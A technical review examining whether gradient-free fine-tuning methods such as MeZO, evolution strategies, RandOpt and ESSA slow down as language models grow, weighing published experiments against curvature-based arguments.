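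Estimates of the whole range of curvatures exist for much larger models, but they are crude. *HessFormer* (2025) covers a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) covers OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion. Both run the Lanczos method for only about ten iterations, so they approximate billions of curvatures with about ten values. This is far too coarse to distinguish many curvatures of zero from many at a millionth of the largest. The second study found large negative curvatures, on general text instead of a fine-tuning task, and describes its plot as "only indicative".

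Neither Malladi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a measured effective rank for any language model. No one seems to have measured how effective rank changes across several sizes of one model family. That would be the most direct evidence on whether small-model results carry over.

### How many directions fine-tuning needs

The best indirect evidence comes from experiments on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values with which fine-tuning still works. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) froze a model's original weights and added to each one a different random linear combination of a few trainable numbers. With 200 such numbers, the resulting weights can vary only within a random 200-dimensional slice of weight space. They trained the numbers with ordinary gradients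 and looked for the fewest that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score (for example, 76.5% accuracy if full fine-tuning reached 85%).

They tested MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which has about 363,000. In both tasks, the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing.

| Model | Approximate weights | Dimensions needed, MRPC | Dimensions needed, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
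| BERT-Base | 110 million | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 207 | 774 |

The larger version of each model needed fewer dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on MRPC across eight families of existing models, including T5 and XLNet. They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and tested it every 10,000 steps on six tasks. The model needed fewer and fewer dimensions throughout pretraining, which supports the view that pretraining prepares a model for fine-tuning in few directions.

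The trend with size is less certain than the trend with pretraining. A clean test would require pretraining models of different sizes in the same way. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to do this, so the models they compared differ in training as well as size. The result also depends on the method. The numbers above come from a version that learns a separate scale for each layer. Without those scales, BERT-Large needed more dimensions than BERT-Base on MRPC (2,493 versus 1,861).

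A low intrinsic dimension is some evidence for a low effective rank, though the two are different quantities. Any movement within a random slice also moves the model slightly along all the shallow directions. If the curvatures of those directions had a large sum, these small movements would raise the loss by more than the useful part of the movement lowered it, and fine-tuning within a small slice would not work.

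Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, tested random slices on quadratic functions with known curvatures. When 128 directions were equally sharp and the rest were flat, the effective rank was 128, and about half of the 115-dimensional slices reached the target loss. When 1,024 curvatures fell off as 1/*i*, the effective rank was only about 7.5, but slices needed about 686 dimensions to reach the target half of the time. Effective rank can thus be much lower than intrinsic dimension, which favours the view that small-model results carry over.

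But the same experiments weaken the argument from model size. Cheng and colleagues kept the curvatures and the distance to the solution fixed and changed only the direction of the solution, and the required dimension changed by a factor of up to 37. A larger pretrained model could therefore have a lower intrinsic dimension because its starting point is better placed, without having a lower effective rank.

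The measurements on RoBERTa-Large are also compatible with an effective rank that grows with model size. If a model with 355 million weights has 200 sharp directions and a curvature of one millionth in every other direction, its effective rank is 555. That is of the same order as the 207 and 774 dimensions that RoBERTa-Large needed. At a trillion weights, the same pattern gives an effective rank of about a million. The downward trend across model families is evidence against such growth, but it is too uneven to rule it out.

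### Nearly the right predictions from a nearly perpendicular step

Li and colleagues judge a step by its effect on the model's outputs, without starting from effective rank. Take one output, such as the score that the model gives to a certain word after a certain sentence, and let *a* be its gradient with respect to the weights. A small first-order step changes the output by $-\eta\,a\cdot g$. A gradient-free step with *n* perturbations changes it by −η times the average of $(a\cdot z)(z\cdot g)$ over those perturbations. The mean of that average is $a\cdot g$, exactly as for the first-order step, and its standard deviation is

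$$\sqrt{\frac{\|a\|^2\|g\|^2+(a\cdot g)^2}{n}} ,$$

which does not contain *d*.

If *a* and *g* point the same way and *n* is 50, the change in the output is typically within about 20% of the first-order change. The step is still nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but almost all of it is also perpendicular to *a*, and that part has no effect on this output, at least as long as the step is small.

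The approximation is worse for outputs that the training example should hardly affect. If the cosine of the angle between *a* and *g* is 0.1, the typical error with 50 perturbations is about 140% of the correct change. With MeZO's single perturbation, the error is about 140% even when the two gradients are parallel. MeZO can compensate by taking many small steps, whose errors partly cancel, but this requires more forward passes.

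Li and colleagues prove a bound for all *V* outputs of a model together. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table of the products of output gradients on two examples, which determines how training on one example changes the predictions on the other. Random perturbations give an approximate version of this table. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result about random projections, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of perturbations and the number of gradients in the table, but not on their length *d*. The resulting error in the predictions is at most of order

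$$\sqrt{\frac{V\log V}{n}} ,$$

multiplied by terms for the learning rate and the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights.

For a language model, *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The OPT models that Li and colleagues tested have a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so *V* log *V* is about 544,000. The square root is about 740 with one perturbation and 104 with 50, and reducing it to 1 would take roughly half a million perturbations per step. The bound is much too loose to explain why MeZO works. The actual error can be far smaller for tasks that involve only a few words, such as classification.

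Li and colleagues illustrated the theory with LeNet, an image classifier with 29,624 weights, trained on handwritten digits. They compared the approximate and exact kernels using 1 to 125 perturbations. At 125, the relative error was about 0.34 for the similar digits 4 and 9, while the kernels for 0 and 1 still looked clearly different. In a separate test with 50 perturbations, they increased the number of outputs of a small artificial network. The relative error rose from 0.28 with 2 outputs to 1.47 with 100 and 3.69 with 1,000, where the error was several times as large as the kernel itself.

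Their test on language models is more relevant to the effect of size. They trained OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using between 1 and 100 perturbations per step. At every size, about 50 perturbations were enough for the model's predictions to closely follow those from first-order training. This is direct evidence that the number needed did not grow as the models became ten times larger, though only for one simple task.

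Li and colleagues limit their theory to fine-tuning in which the kernel changes slowly and to tasks with short outputs. In a longer response, each word affects the ones that follow, and the effective number of outputs grows with length. Preference training scores entire responses, so it may need many more perturbations than sentiment classification.

They also conclude that gradient-free training can avoid a dependence on *d* without a low effective rank. This goes further than their proof, which compares the two methods at the same learning rate and ignores effects that grow with the square of the step. In the one-step calculation, the first term, $-\eta\|g\|^2$, was already the same for both methods. The slowdown comes from the second term, which contains the trace of the Hessian and forces gradient-free training to use a lower learning rate. A gradient-free step's squared length is about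 *d*/*n* times that of a first-order step at the same learning rate, so the ignored effects can grow with the model.

If the trace grows in proportion to *d*, the learning rate has to fall as *d* grows, and larger models need more steps even though each step changes the predictions correctly on average. The OPT experiment does not rule this out. If there were 200 sharp directions and the curvature in every other direction were one millionth as large, the effective rank would rise only from 325 in the smallest of the three models to 1,500 in the largest, and the difference might not show up in runs with a conservative learning rate.

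## The case that larger models are easier to tune without gradients

If the extra weights in a larger model mostly add flat directions, size may not slow gradient-free training. Size could even help if, after better pretraining, many small changes to a large model's weights improve it at particular tasks. Two groups tested these ideas in early 2026 by randomly perturbing copies of models of different sizes and counting how often the copies improved.

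### Thirty perturbations at every size

Liang and colleagues tested the versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC-C (multiple-choice science questions) and WinoGrande (sentences with a blank and two options for filling it). For each model, task and noise scale, they drew pools of 240 perturbations, ran every perturbed copy on the same 320 questions and recorded the change in accuracy.

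They then picked *N* perturbed copies at random from a pool and repeated this many times to find the average gain from the best of *N*. They divided this gain by the share of questions that the unperturbed model got wrong, because the models had different amounts of room to improve. On GSM8K, the smallest unperturbed model answered 61% correctly and the largest 94%. At a noise scale of 0.0003, the gain rose quickly with *N* and levelled off at about 30 to 40 perturbations. This happened on all three tasks, and larger models did not need more perturbations to reach that point.

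Liang and colleagues explain this by low-dimensional curvature, meaning that only a small number *k* of steep directions matter and that *k* does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. A random perturbation's component along each steep direction has the same normal distribution whether the model has a billion weights or a trillion. If these components alone determine whether a perturbation helps, the chance of an improvement does not depend on the number of weights. Many different perturbations also have nearly the same *k* components, so the search does not have to find one rare direction. Liang and colleagues also use low-dimensional curvature to explain why reward often rises and later falls during training.

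They estimate the effective rank on GSM8K at all four sizes and find that it falls as the models grow, though they do not claim that larger models have fewer steep directions. This is the closest thing to a measurement of effective rank across one model family. However, the estimate is of a smoothed reward instead of a training loss, and it uses right-or-wrong scores for only 100 questions. The estimates also come from random perturbations, so their noise grows with the number of weights.

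### One good perturbation and a whole training run

We can learn little about the models from the levelling off near 30 because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, expected maxima generally flatten out in this way. For random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations, the largest of 30 averages 2.04 and the largest of 50 averages 2.25. About 29 draws are enough to reach 90% of the value at 50, the largest population they plotted.

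Finding an improvement is also easy in principle. If a perturbation is small enough, *z* and −*z* have opposite effects on a smooth loss, so half of all perturbations improve it, however many weights the model has. This is true even in the classical worst case. Size matters because it can limit how far a perturbation can go before curvature cancels the gain. In the notation of the earlier one-step calculation, moving to the best of 30 perturbed copies changes the loss by about

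$$-2.04\,\epsilon\,\|g\|+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by $4.2\,\|g\|^2/2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, compared with $\|g\|^2/2\kappa$ for a step along the exact gradient. If every direction were equally curved, matching one gradient step would take about 360 million such moves for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 1.7 billion moves for one with 7 billion weights, but the gain from a single move would level off near 30 perturbations at both sizes. A constant population size is therefore compatible with a scaling exponent of 1.

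The average change in accuracy in the same data is more informative. The slope term averages zero over random perturbations, so the average change mainly reflects the trace of the Hessian. For each model size, the table gives the share of copies that improved and the average change in percentage points. The averages come from multiplying Liang and colleagues' normalised results by each model's room for improvement.

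| Task and noise scale | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.0001 | 3% (−2.0) | 87% (+1.3) | 30% (−0.2) | 65% (+0.3) |
| GSM8K, 0.001 | 0% (−9.1) | 44% (+0.1) | 29% (−0.9) | 11% (−1.1) |
| ARC-C, 0.001 | 17% (−2.9) | 31% (−0.3) | 10% (−1.1) | 21% (−0.4) |
| WinoGrande, 0.001 | 37% (+0.5) | 58% (+0.6) | 16% (−1.0) | 25% (−0.6) |

If the trace grew in proportion to the number of weights, the average damage would be 14 times as large at 7 billion weights as at 0.5 billion. On GSM8K and ARC-C it was much smaller than that. WinoGrande is less helpful because the smallest model scored 47%, worse than guessing. These averages are better evidence against a slowdown proportional to *d* than the population curves are. But accuracy is a crude substitute for the loss, and the slowdown also depends on κ, the curvature along the gradient, which Liang and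 colleagues did not measure.

All these measurements also start from the original model. After a few hundred updates, the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

### Solution density in *Neural Thickets*

Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola make the stronger claim, in *Neural Thickets*, that improvements become more common as models grow. They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the score *s* by at least a margin *m*:

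$$\delta(m)=\Pr\left[s(\theta+\epsilon z)\ge s(\theta)+m\right].$$

If 120 out of 1,000 perturbed copies beat the original model by at least five percentage points, the density for that margin is 0.12.

Gan and Isola drew 1,000 perturbations for each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using the same noise scale of 0.005 for all of them. The density rose steadily with model size for several margins. In a related test with 500 perturbations per model, the share of perturbed copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

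The set of weight perturbations around a large model has been called a thicket. Most of them are specialists, meaning that a perturbation that helps with one task tends to hurt others, and this tendency also grew with model size. A typical perturbation would therefore produce a smaller gain on a mixed set of training prompts than on a single benchmark.

Gan and Isola designed RandOpt to exploit the thicket. It samples up to 5,000 perturbations at once, scores each perturbed copy of the model on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. Those 50 copies then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 6.7% to 52.7%, and that of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 64.8% to 85.0%. With equal training compute, RandOpt was competitive with evolution strategies and reinforcement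 learning.

RandOpt needs a pretrained model. Networks without pretraining stayed near zero at every size, and RandOpt also did not improve GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. Gan and Isola looked for the cause in a much smaller network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 perturbations predicted the test line well. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, many did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the test line so well that perturbations could not improve it. Varied pretraining therefore mattered even with network size held fixed. The larger Qwen2.5 models also perform better before any tuning, so the trend across them could reflect size, a better starting model, or both.

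### Does density measure ease of training?

At a fixed noise scale, perturbations get longer as models grow. At a scale of 0.005, for example, the length is about 112 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and about 894 for one with 32 billion. A longer perturbation should do more damage, particularly since wider networks usually have smaller individual weights. Larger models also have less room to improve on most benchmarks. Both differences make the test harder for larger models, so neither can explain the rising density.

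The choice of noise scale is a more serious problem. A small model may have many improvements closer to its original weights than Gan and Isola searched. In Liang and colleagues' tests on ARC-C, 17% of perturbations improved the smallest model at a noise scale of 0.001, but 76% did at 0.0001. MeZO and evolution strategies usually use noise scales of 0.001 or below, and in this range Liang and colleagues found that the share of perturbations that helped did not rise steadily with model size.

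The two studies are also hard to reconcile at larger noise scales. At a noise scale of 0.003, none of Liang and colleagues' GSM8K perturbations helped any model of up to 7 billion weights. Gan and Isola used even more noise and found that most perturbations did not harm a 32-billion-weight model. The density might rise mainly above 7 billion weights, or the difference might come from scoring. Liang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the final number was right, and their 1.5-billion-weight model scored 80% on GSM8K training problems before perturbation. Gan and Isola used a stricter answer checker, and the same model scored 58.8% on the test problems before perturbation.

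When scoring rejects correct answers in the wrong format, tuning can raise the score just by fixing the format. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had answered incorrectly. They analyzed only one model size this way, so the results do not show whether formatting contributes to the rise in density with model size.

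Comparing every copy with a single original model adds another source of error. With extremely small perturbations, about half of the copies should improve, yet on GSM8K at a perturbation size of 0.0001, 3% improved for one model and 87% for another. One likely reason is that the original model's score depends partly on luck with borderline questions. If it happens to get many of them right, almost every copy looks worse, and the opposite happens if it gets many wrong.

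Even a perfectly measured density has a limited meaning for training. For a loss that is close to quadratic over the distance of the perturbation, with many directions contributing to the trace, the share of perturbations that lower it is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2\|g\|}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *x*. If the damage from curvature equals one standard deviation of the slope's effect, 16% of perturbations help. If it equals two standard deviations, about 2% do. With no damage from curvature, the share is 50%. A rise from near zero towards one half therefore suggests that larger models tolerate noise better relative to their slope. This would help gradient-free training by allowing a higher learning rate.

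Raising the share of perturbations that help above one half is less useful, because it means that noise improves the model on average, so *z* and −*z* often both help. MeZO subtracts one score from the other, which cancels any improvement they share, and evolution strategies remove it by subtracting the population's mean score. If 64% of perturbations help, training still has to learn from the differences in their scores.

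### The same gains from a frozen model

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that RandOpt improves accuracy but questioned the explanation. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, perturbing all weights and voting among the best 50 copies raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing any one component of the first layer block, and nothing else, recovered at least 85% of this gain.

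Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and altered the model's logits, the scores it computes for every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. For each member of the ensemble, they drew a random number for each token and added it to that token's logit. Each member kept the same random numbers for all questions and at every position in its answers, so its scores were always shifted toward the same tokens. As in RandOpt, they tested many members on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and took a majority vote.

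A direct comparison used Gan and Isola's code and data, with 5,000 perturbations per method. It tested four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on seven tasks each, for a total of 28 model-task pairs. In 22 pairs, perturbing the logits and perturbing the weights did not differ significantly. Perturbing the logits did better in three pairs and worse in three. Three of the 22 ties are weak evidence, because on a chemistry task both methods scored exactly what a Qwen model would get by always giving the most common answer. The mathematics results are more informative. Perturbing the logits was never significantly worse on those tasks, and on Countdown it beat weight perturbation by 7.2 points with the 1.5-billion-weight model.

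Voting alone explains much of the gain in strong models. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 ordinary answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took the most common one, which scored 92.0% on Countdown. The corresponding baseline in *Neural Thickets* scored only 66.8%, which made RandOpt look much better. Selection matters more for weaker models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, plain voting scored 24.9%, weight perturbation 33.2% and logit perturbation 40.4%.

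The success of RandOpt is therefore no longer good evidence that its 50 members are experts in the task. Dufour and colleagues also found that the best single member for OLMo on Countdown beat the original model by 11 points on the examples used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Chance can produce much of such a gap. If each perturbation changed 16 out of 320 answers, with improvements and errors equally likely, the best of 30 copies would still get about 8 more answers right than the original. Liang and colleagues chose and scored each copy on the same questions, so chance may also have inflated their best-of-*N* gains.

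The measured solution densities are still evidence for this case. Dufour and colleagues did not measure how density changes with size, and their language models stop at 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola's go up to 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues also say that useful structure may still exist near the original weights. They argue on theoretical grounds that a small weight perturbation acts mainly by shifting the logits. A linear approximation of that shift correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's preferred token at a noise scale of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where this argument is much weaker.

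Another of their tests is weak evidence on whether only a few directions matter. The 50 selected perturbations were no more alike in direction than random ones, but this would happen even if all 50 shared a useful component. If each had a component two standard deviations long in one important direction, the cosine between any two would average only about one billionth in a model with 7 billion weights.

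### Wide and narrow behavioural regions

Later work links the density of experts to how precisely a behaviour has to be set. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a "shift adapter", which adds one vector to the model's internal activations after each layer and uses the same vectors for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, the adapter reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has about 40,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA in its standard setting has 9.2 million.

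This supports the view that fine-tuning needs few directions, since most of the ability already exists in the model. It also gives a way to measure how much error a behaviour tolerates. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters for nine behaviours, such as answering in a certain language or applying an arbitrary letter cipher. They then lengthened or shortened each trained shift and rotated it away from its original direction. A behaviour's region is the set of lengths and angles that preserve at least half of the gain.

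They compared the size of these regions with the results of a random search. For each model, the search drew 300 weight perturbations at several noise scales, kept the 20 best and tested them on new examples. A perturbation counted as an expert only if it still improved the model on those examples, which avoids the selection problem in the best-of-*N* results. On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models.

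For the nine behaviours, it found them in only eight models. Among the 72 model-behaviour pairs in this group, those with wider regions tended to have more experts (rank correlation 0.43). None of the pairs in the narrowest quarter of regions had an expert, compared with 17% in the widest quarter. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions had no experts in any model.

The correlation is moderate, and the 72 pairs are not independent because they come from eight models. The regions also describe changes to activations, while the search changed weights. Still, these results are consistent with random search succeeding when the target is broad. Gröger and colleagues link the number of experts to the width of the region, not to model size. On this account, larger models would be easier to tune only if their regions were wider. Even then, a high density of experts on GSM8K would not guarantee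 a high density for a narrower behaviour.

### Why one study needs one perturbation and another needs 30

Reported population sizes also differ for reasons other than the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues used a single mirrored pair per step on models of up to 66 billion weights, while Liang and colleagues used populations of 10 to 30 on a model with 1.5 billion. If the number of weights determined the population size, the larger models should have needed larger populations.

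In their paper for the ICML 2026 conference, Cho and Han attribute the difference mainly to ties between coarse rewards and to the rescaling of scores, and they estimate how often ties occur. Suppose that each copy answers *B* questions with accuracy *p*, and that ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same question. The difference in the number of correct answers then has a variance of 2*Bp*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). Approximating it by a normal distribution gives the probability of a tie:

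$$q\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}} .$$

All *N* pairs tie with probability $q^N$, and the step then provides no training signal. Cho and Han measured how often pairs tied on GSM8K before training and used this rate to calculate how many pairs are needed for a 95% chance that at least one does not tie.

| Model | Ties with 4 questions | Pairs needed | Ties with 16 questions | Pairs needed |
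|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.5% | 3 | 16.5% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.0% | 4 | 19.0% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 5 | 22.0% | 2 |

The formula does not include the number of weights. Size matters indirectly, because the two copies of a larger model agreed on more questions and so tied more often. If a model solved 95% of the problems and its copies agreed as much as those of the 7-billion-weight model, about 53% of its pairs would tie with 16 questions, and it would need five pairs. Harder problems or larger batches would bring the number of pairs back down.

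Cho and Han show that, for a continuous loss, many steps with one pair of perturbations each produce the same average movement and variance as fewer steps with 30 pairs each, if the total number of perturbations is the same. The learning rate must rise in proportion to the population, and the loss must be nearly linear over the distance covered. The same reasoning applies to gradient-free DPO, so its population size can be chosen to suit the available hardware.

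Cho and Han's training runs give some support to the idea that capable models are easier to tune. With two mirrored pairs per step and no rescaling of rewards, the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models improved on both GSM8K and TREC, a question-classification task. The 0.5-billion-weight model improved on TREC but not on GSM8K, where its accuracy started at about 31%. Its success on TREC suggests that ease of tuning depends on how well a model already performs the task. Larger models often perform better before tuning, but that performance also depends on the task and on pretraining.

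## What gradient-free runs on larger models have shown

Full training runs show whether a model keeps improving after the first step. Several groups have now trained models of 7 to 72 billion weights without gradients. Measuring how the slowdown grows with model size requires a first-order baseline and matching runs at other sizes, and few of these experiments have both.

### MeZO at 13, 30 and 66 billion weights

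In 2023, Malladi and colleagues compared MeZO with first-order training on 11 language tasks, using OPT-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. MeZO beat first-order training or came within 1 point of it on seven tasks. The table lists scores for the six tasks where the two methods differed by more than a point.

| Task | Untuned model | MeZO | First-order training |
|---|---|---|---|
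| Entailment (CB) | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WIC) | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Reading questions with several correct answers (MultiRC) | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| Filling in a missing name (ReCoRD) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |

MeZO's two clear wins, on ReCoRD and COPA, came on tasks where first-order training made the model worse. On ReCoRD, MeZO scored only half a point above the untuned model, so it won mainly by avoiding that decline. The count of seven also takes the best of three versions of MeZO for each task (training all the weights, LoRA and prefix tuning). The classical noise argument applies most directly to the version that trains all the weights, which on its own matched or beat first-order training on six tasks.

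Malladi and colleagues also ran MeZO for 20,000 steps on the versions of OPT with 30 and 66 billion weights, but their main results include no first-order baseline at these sizes. On the six tasks they ran at both of these sizes and at 13 billion weights, training raised the average score from about 53 to 74.1 at 13 billion, from about 47 to 74.1 at 30 billion and from about 56 to 73.5 at 66 billion.

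If the slowdown were proportional to the number of weights, 20,000 steps at 66 billion weights would achieve about as much as 3,900 steps at 13 billion. The scores show no sign of such a loss, but they would also be similar if the smaller model had done most of its learning by step 3,900. Larger models usually reach higher scores with first-order training, so similar scores could mean that gradient-free training falls further behind first-order training as models grow. On RTE, another entailment task, the largest model finished slightly below its untuned score (66.4% against 67.2%).

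On sentiment classification, MeZO scored 0.6 points below first-order training on both RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, and OPT-13B. But the two models differ in much more than size, and MeZO ran for five times as many steps on RoBERTa-large.

### Evolution strategies from 0.5 to 8 billion weights

The Countdown experiment by Qiu and colleagues comes closest to varying size alone. They trained all the weights of seven models, using a population of 30 and the same noise scale and learning rate for each. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement learning methods for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses backpropagation to make the above-average ones more likely. PPO usually uses a second model that predicts the reward, instead of comparing responses within a group. Qiu and colleagues tuned both baselines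 separately for each model and gave every method the same number of training questions to evaluate.

| Model | Untuned | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
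| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In the classical worst case, the number of perturbations needed to make the same progress grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the Qwen model with 7 billion weights would need 14 times as many as the one with 0.5 billion. But with the same number of perturbations, the larger model gained 36 points and the smaller one gained 14, which is hard to reconcile with a proportional slowdown.

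The Countdown results are weaker evidence that larger models are easier to tune. The larger models were already better at the task, and the advantage of evolution strategies (ES) over reinforcement learning did not grow steadily with size. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 14, 23, 28 and 12 points in the Qwen family and 2, 12 and 10 points in the Llama family.

The slowdown factor is also hard to estimate because the baseline is reinforcement learning. ES usually matched it with less than a fifth of the training evaluations, but reinforcement learning is itself noisy and works poorly when a model almost never produces a correct answer to reinforce, as with the smallest Qwen model. First-order training on a smooth loss has neither problem. Countdown may also be unusually easy to improve on, since Dufour and colleagues made large gains there without changing any weights.

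ES produced similar final results across runs despite its noisy steps. Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give shorter answers, with four runs for each setting. The final reward was about 0.9, and its standard deviation across runs was 0.004 with one ES setting and 0.008 with another. With GRPO, the standard deviation was between 0.038 and 0.062.

Qiu and colleagues added mathematics and two kinds of puzzle (Sudoku and the abstract patterns of ARC-AGI) to the ICML 2026 version of their paper. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES and compared it with three published models trained with reinforcement learning. They describe the result as "competitive", which is weaker than the clear win on Countdown, and the runs they compared were not matched. On the puzzles, they compared ES only with the untuned model.

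Other groups' results are broadly similar. In *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, Abdi (2026) found that ES came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning, but the model lost some earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) reports that larger models need smaller populations.

### ESSA at 32 and 72 billion weights

Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model than any of the above, but adjusted very few numbers in it. Their method, ESSA, starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains pairs of small LoRA matrices attached to four matrices in each layer. Singular value decomposition then splits each LoRA matrix into *r* components, where *r* is the LoRA rank. Each component has directions and one number, its singular value, that sets its strength. ESSA freezes the directions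 and adjusts only the singular values. It does this with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that uses the scores to adapt the size and direction of its perturbations.

With two LoRA matrices for each of the four original ones, the number of trained values is

$$\text{layers}\times 4\times 2r .$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, a rank of 8 gives 1,792 values to search. For Qwen2.5-72B, which has 80 layers, Korotyshova and colleagues used a rank of 4, which gives 2,560. The model is about ten times larger, but the search has only 1.4 times as many dimensions, so success at 72 billion weights hardly tests whether noise grows with the number of weights being trained.

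The baseline for the largest runs was LoRA-GRPO, which uses GRPO to train only the LoRA weights. On a model with 72 billion weights, ESSA averaged 44.7% across six mathematics benchmarks and LoRA-GRPO averaged 44.5%. On a model with 32 billion weights, ESSA averaged 44.0% and LoRA-GRPO averaged 42.5%.

The 72-billion-weight runs were short. Each ESSA update scored 64 perturbed copies on 256 problems, so the reported total of 327,680 responses covers 20 updates. The LoRA-GRPO run completed only 15 batches in 20 hours on eight GPUs, and more training might have improved its result. The LoRA-GRPO run also used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate that worked best on GSM8K with the 7-billion-weight model. Korotyshova and colleagues report full results from their learning-rate searches only for models of 7 and 8 billion weights.

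How well ESSA compares at those smaller sizes also depends on the baseline. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. With Llama-3.1-8B, ESSA scored 55.5% on IFEval and LoRA-GRPO scored 48.3%, but full GRPO, which trains all the weights, reached 69.2%. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, ESSA led LoRA-GRPO by 4.4 points at rank 16 but by only 0.6 at rank 8. Korotyshova and colleagues did not run full GRPO at 32 or 72 billion weights, so matching LoRA-GRPO there does not establish that ESSA matches the best first-order training.

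Another of their experiments suggests that poor results from MeZO can have causes other than model size. They tested several gradient-free methods on the same 3,584 singular values of Qwen2.5-7B, using about 4.6 million responses for each. The model started at 42.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | MATH500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| MeZO | 47.2% |
| Random search | 63.6% |
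| CMA-ES, the ESSA default | 70.6% |
| Plain evolution strategy | 73.6% |

MeZO did worse than random search when all the methods searched the same space of only a few thousand dimensions. The difference must come from how each method chooses its steps and turns scores into updates. So if MeZO fails on a large model, the failure by itself is weak evidence that the number of weights caused it.

Korotyshova and colleagues also compared ESSA with the method of Qiu and colleagues on Countdown, using Qwen2.5-7B. Qiu and colleagues' method trains all 7 billion weights, while ESSA trains far fewer values. With populations of 48, both improved at about the same rate. Malladi and colleagues likewise found similar speeds for full training and LoRA. Both results count against a slowdown proportional to the number of trained values, but the ESSA comparison cannot give a scaling exponent for larger models.

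### EGGROLL and very large populations

Training all the weights with ES runs into a hardware problem when the population is large. GPUs are fast when they can use the same weights for many inputs, but each perturbed copy has different weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved most of this problem with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, the perturbation of a weight matrix *M* is the product of two random vectors, $ab^{\top}$. For an input *u*, written as a row, the layer then computes

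$$u\,(M+\epsilon\,ab^{\top})^{\top}=uM^{\top}+\epsilon\,(u\cdot b)\,a^{\top}.$$

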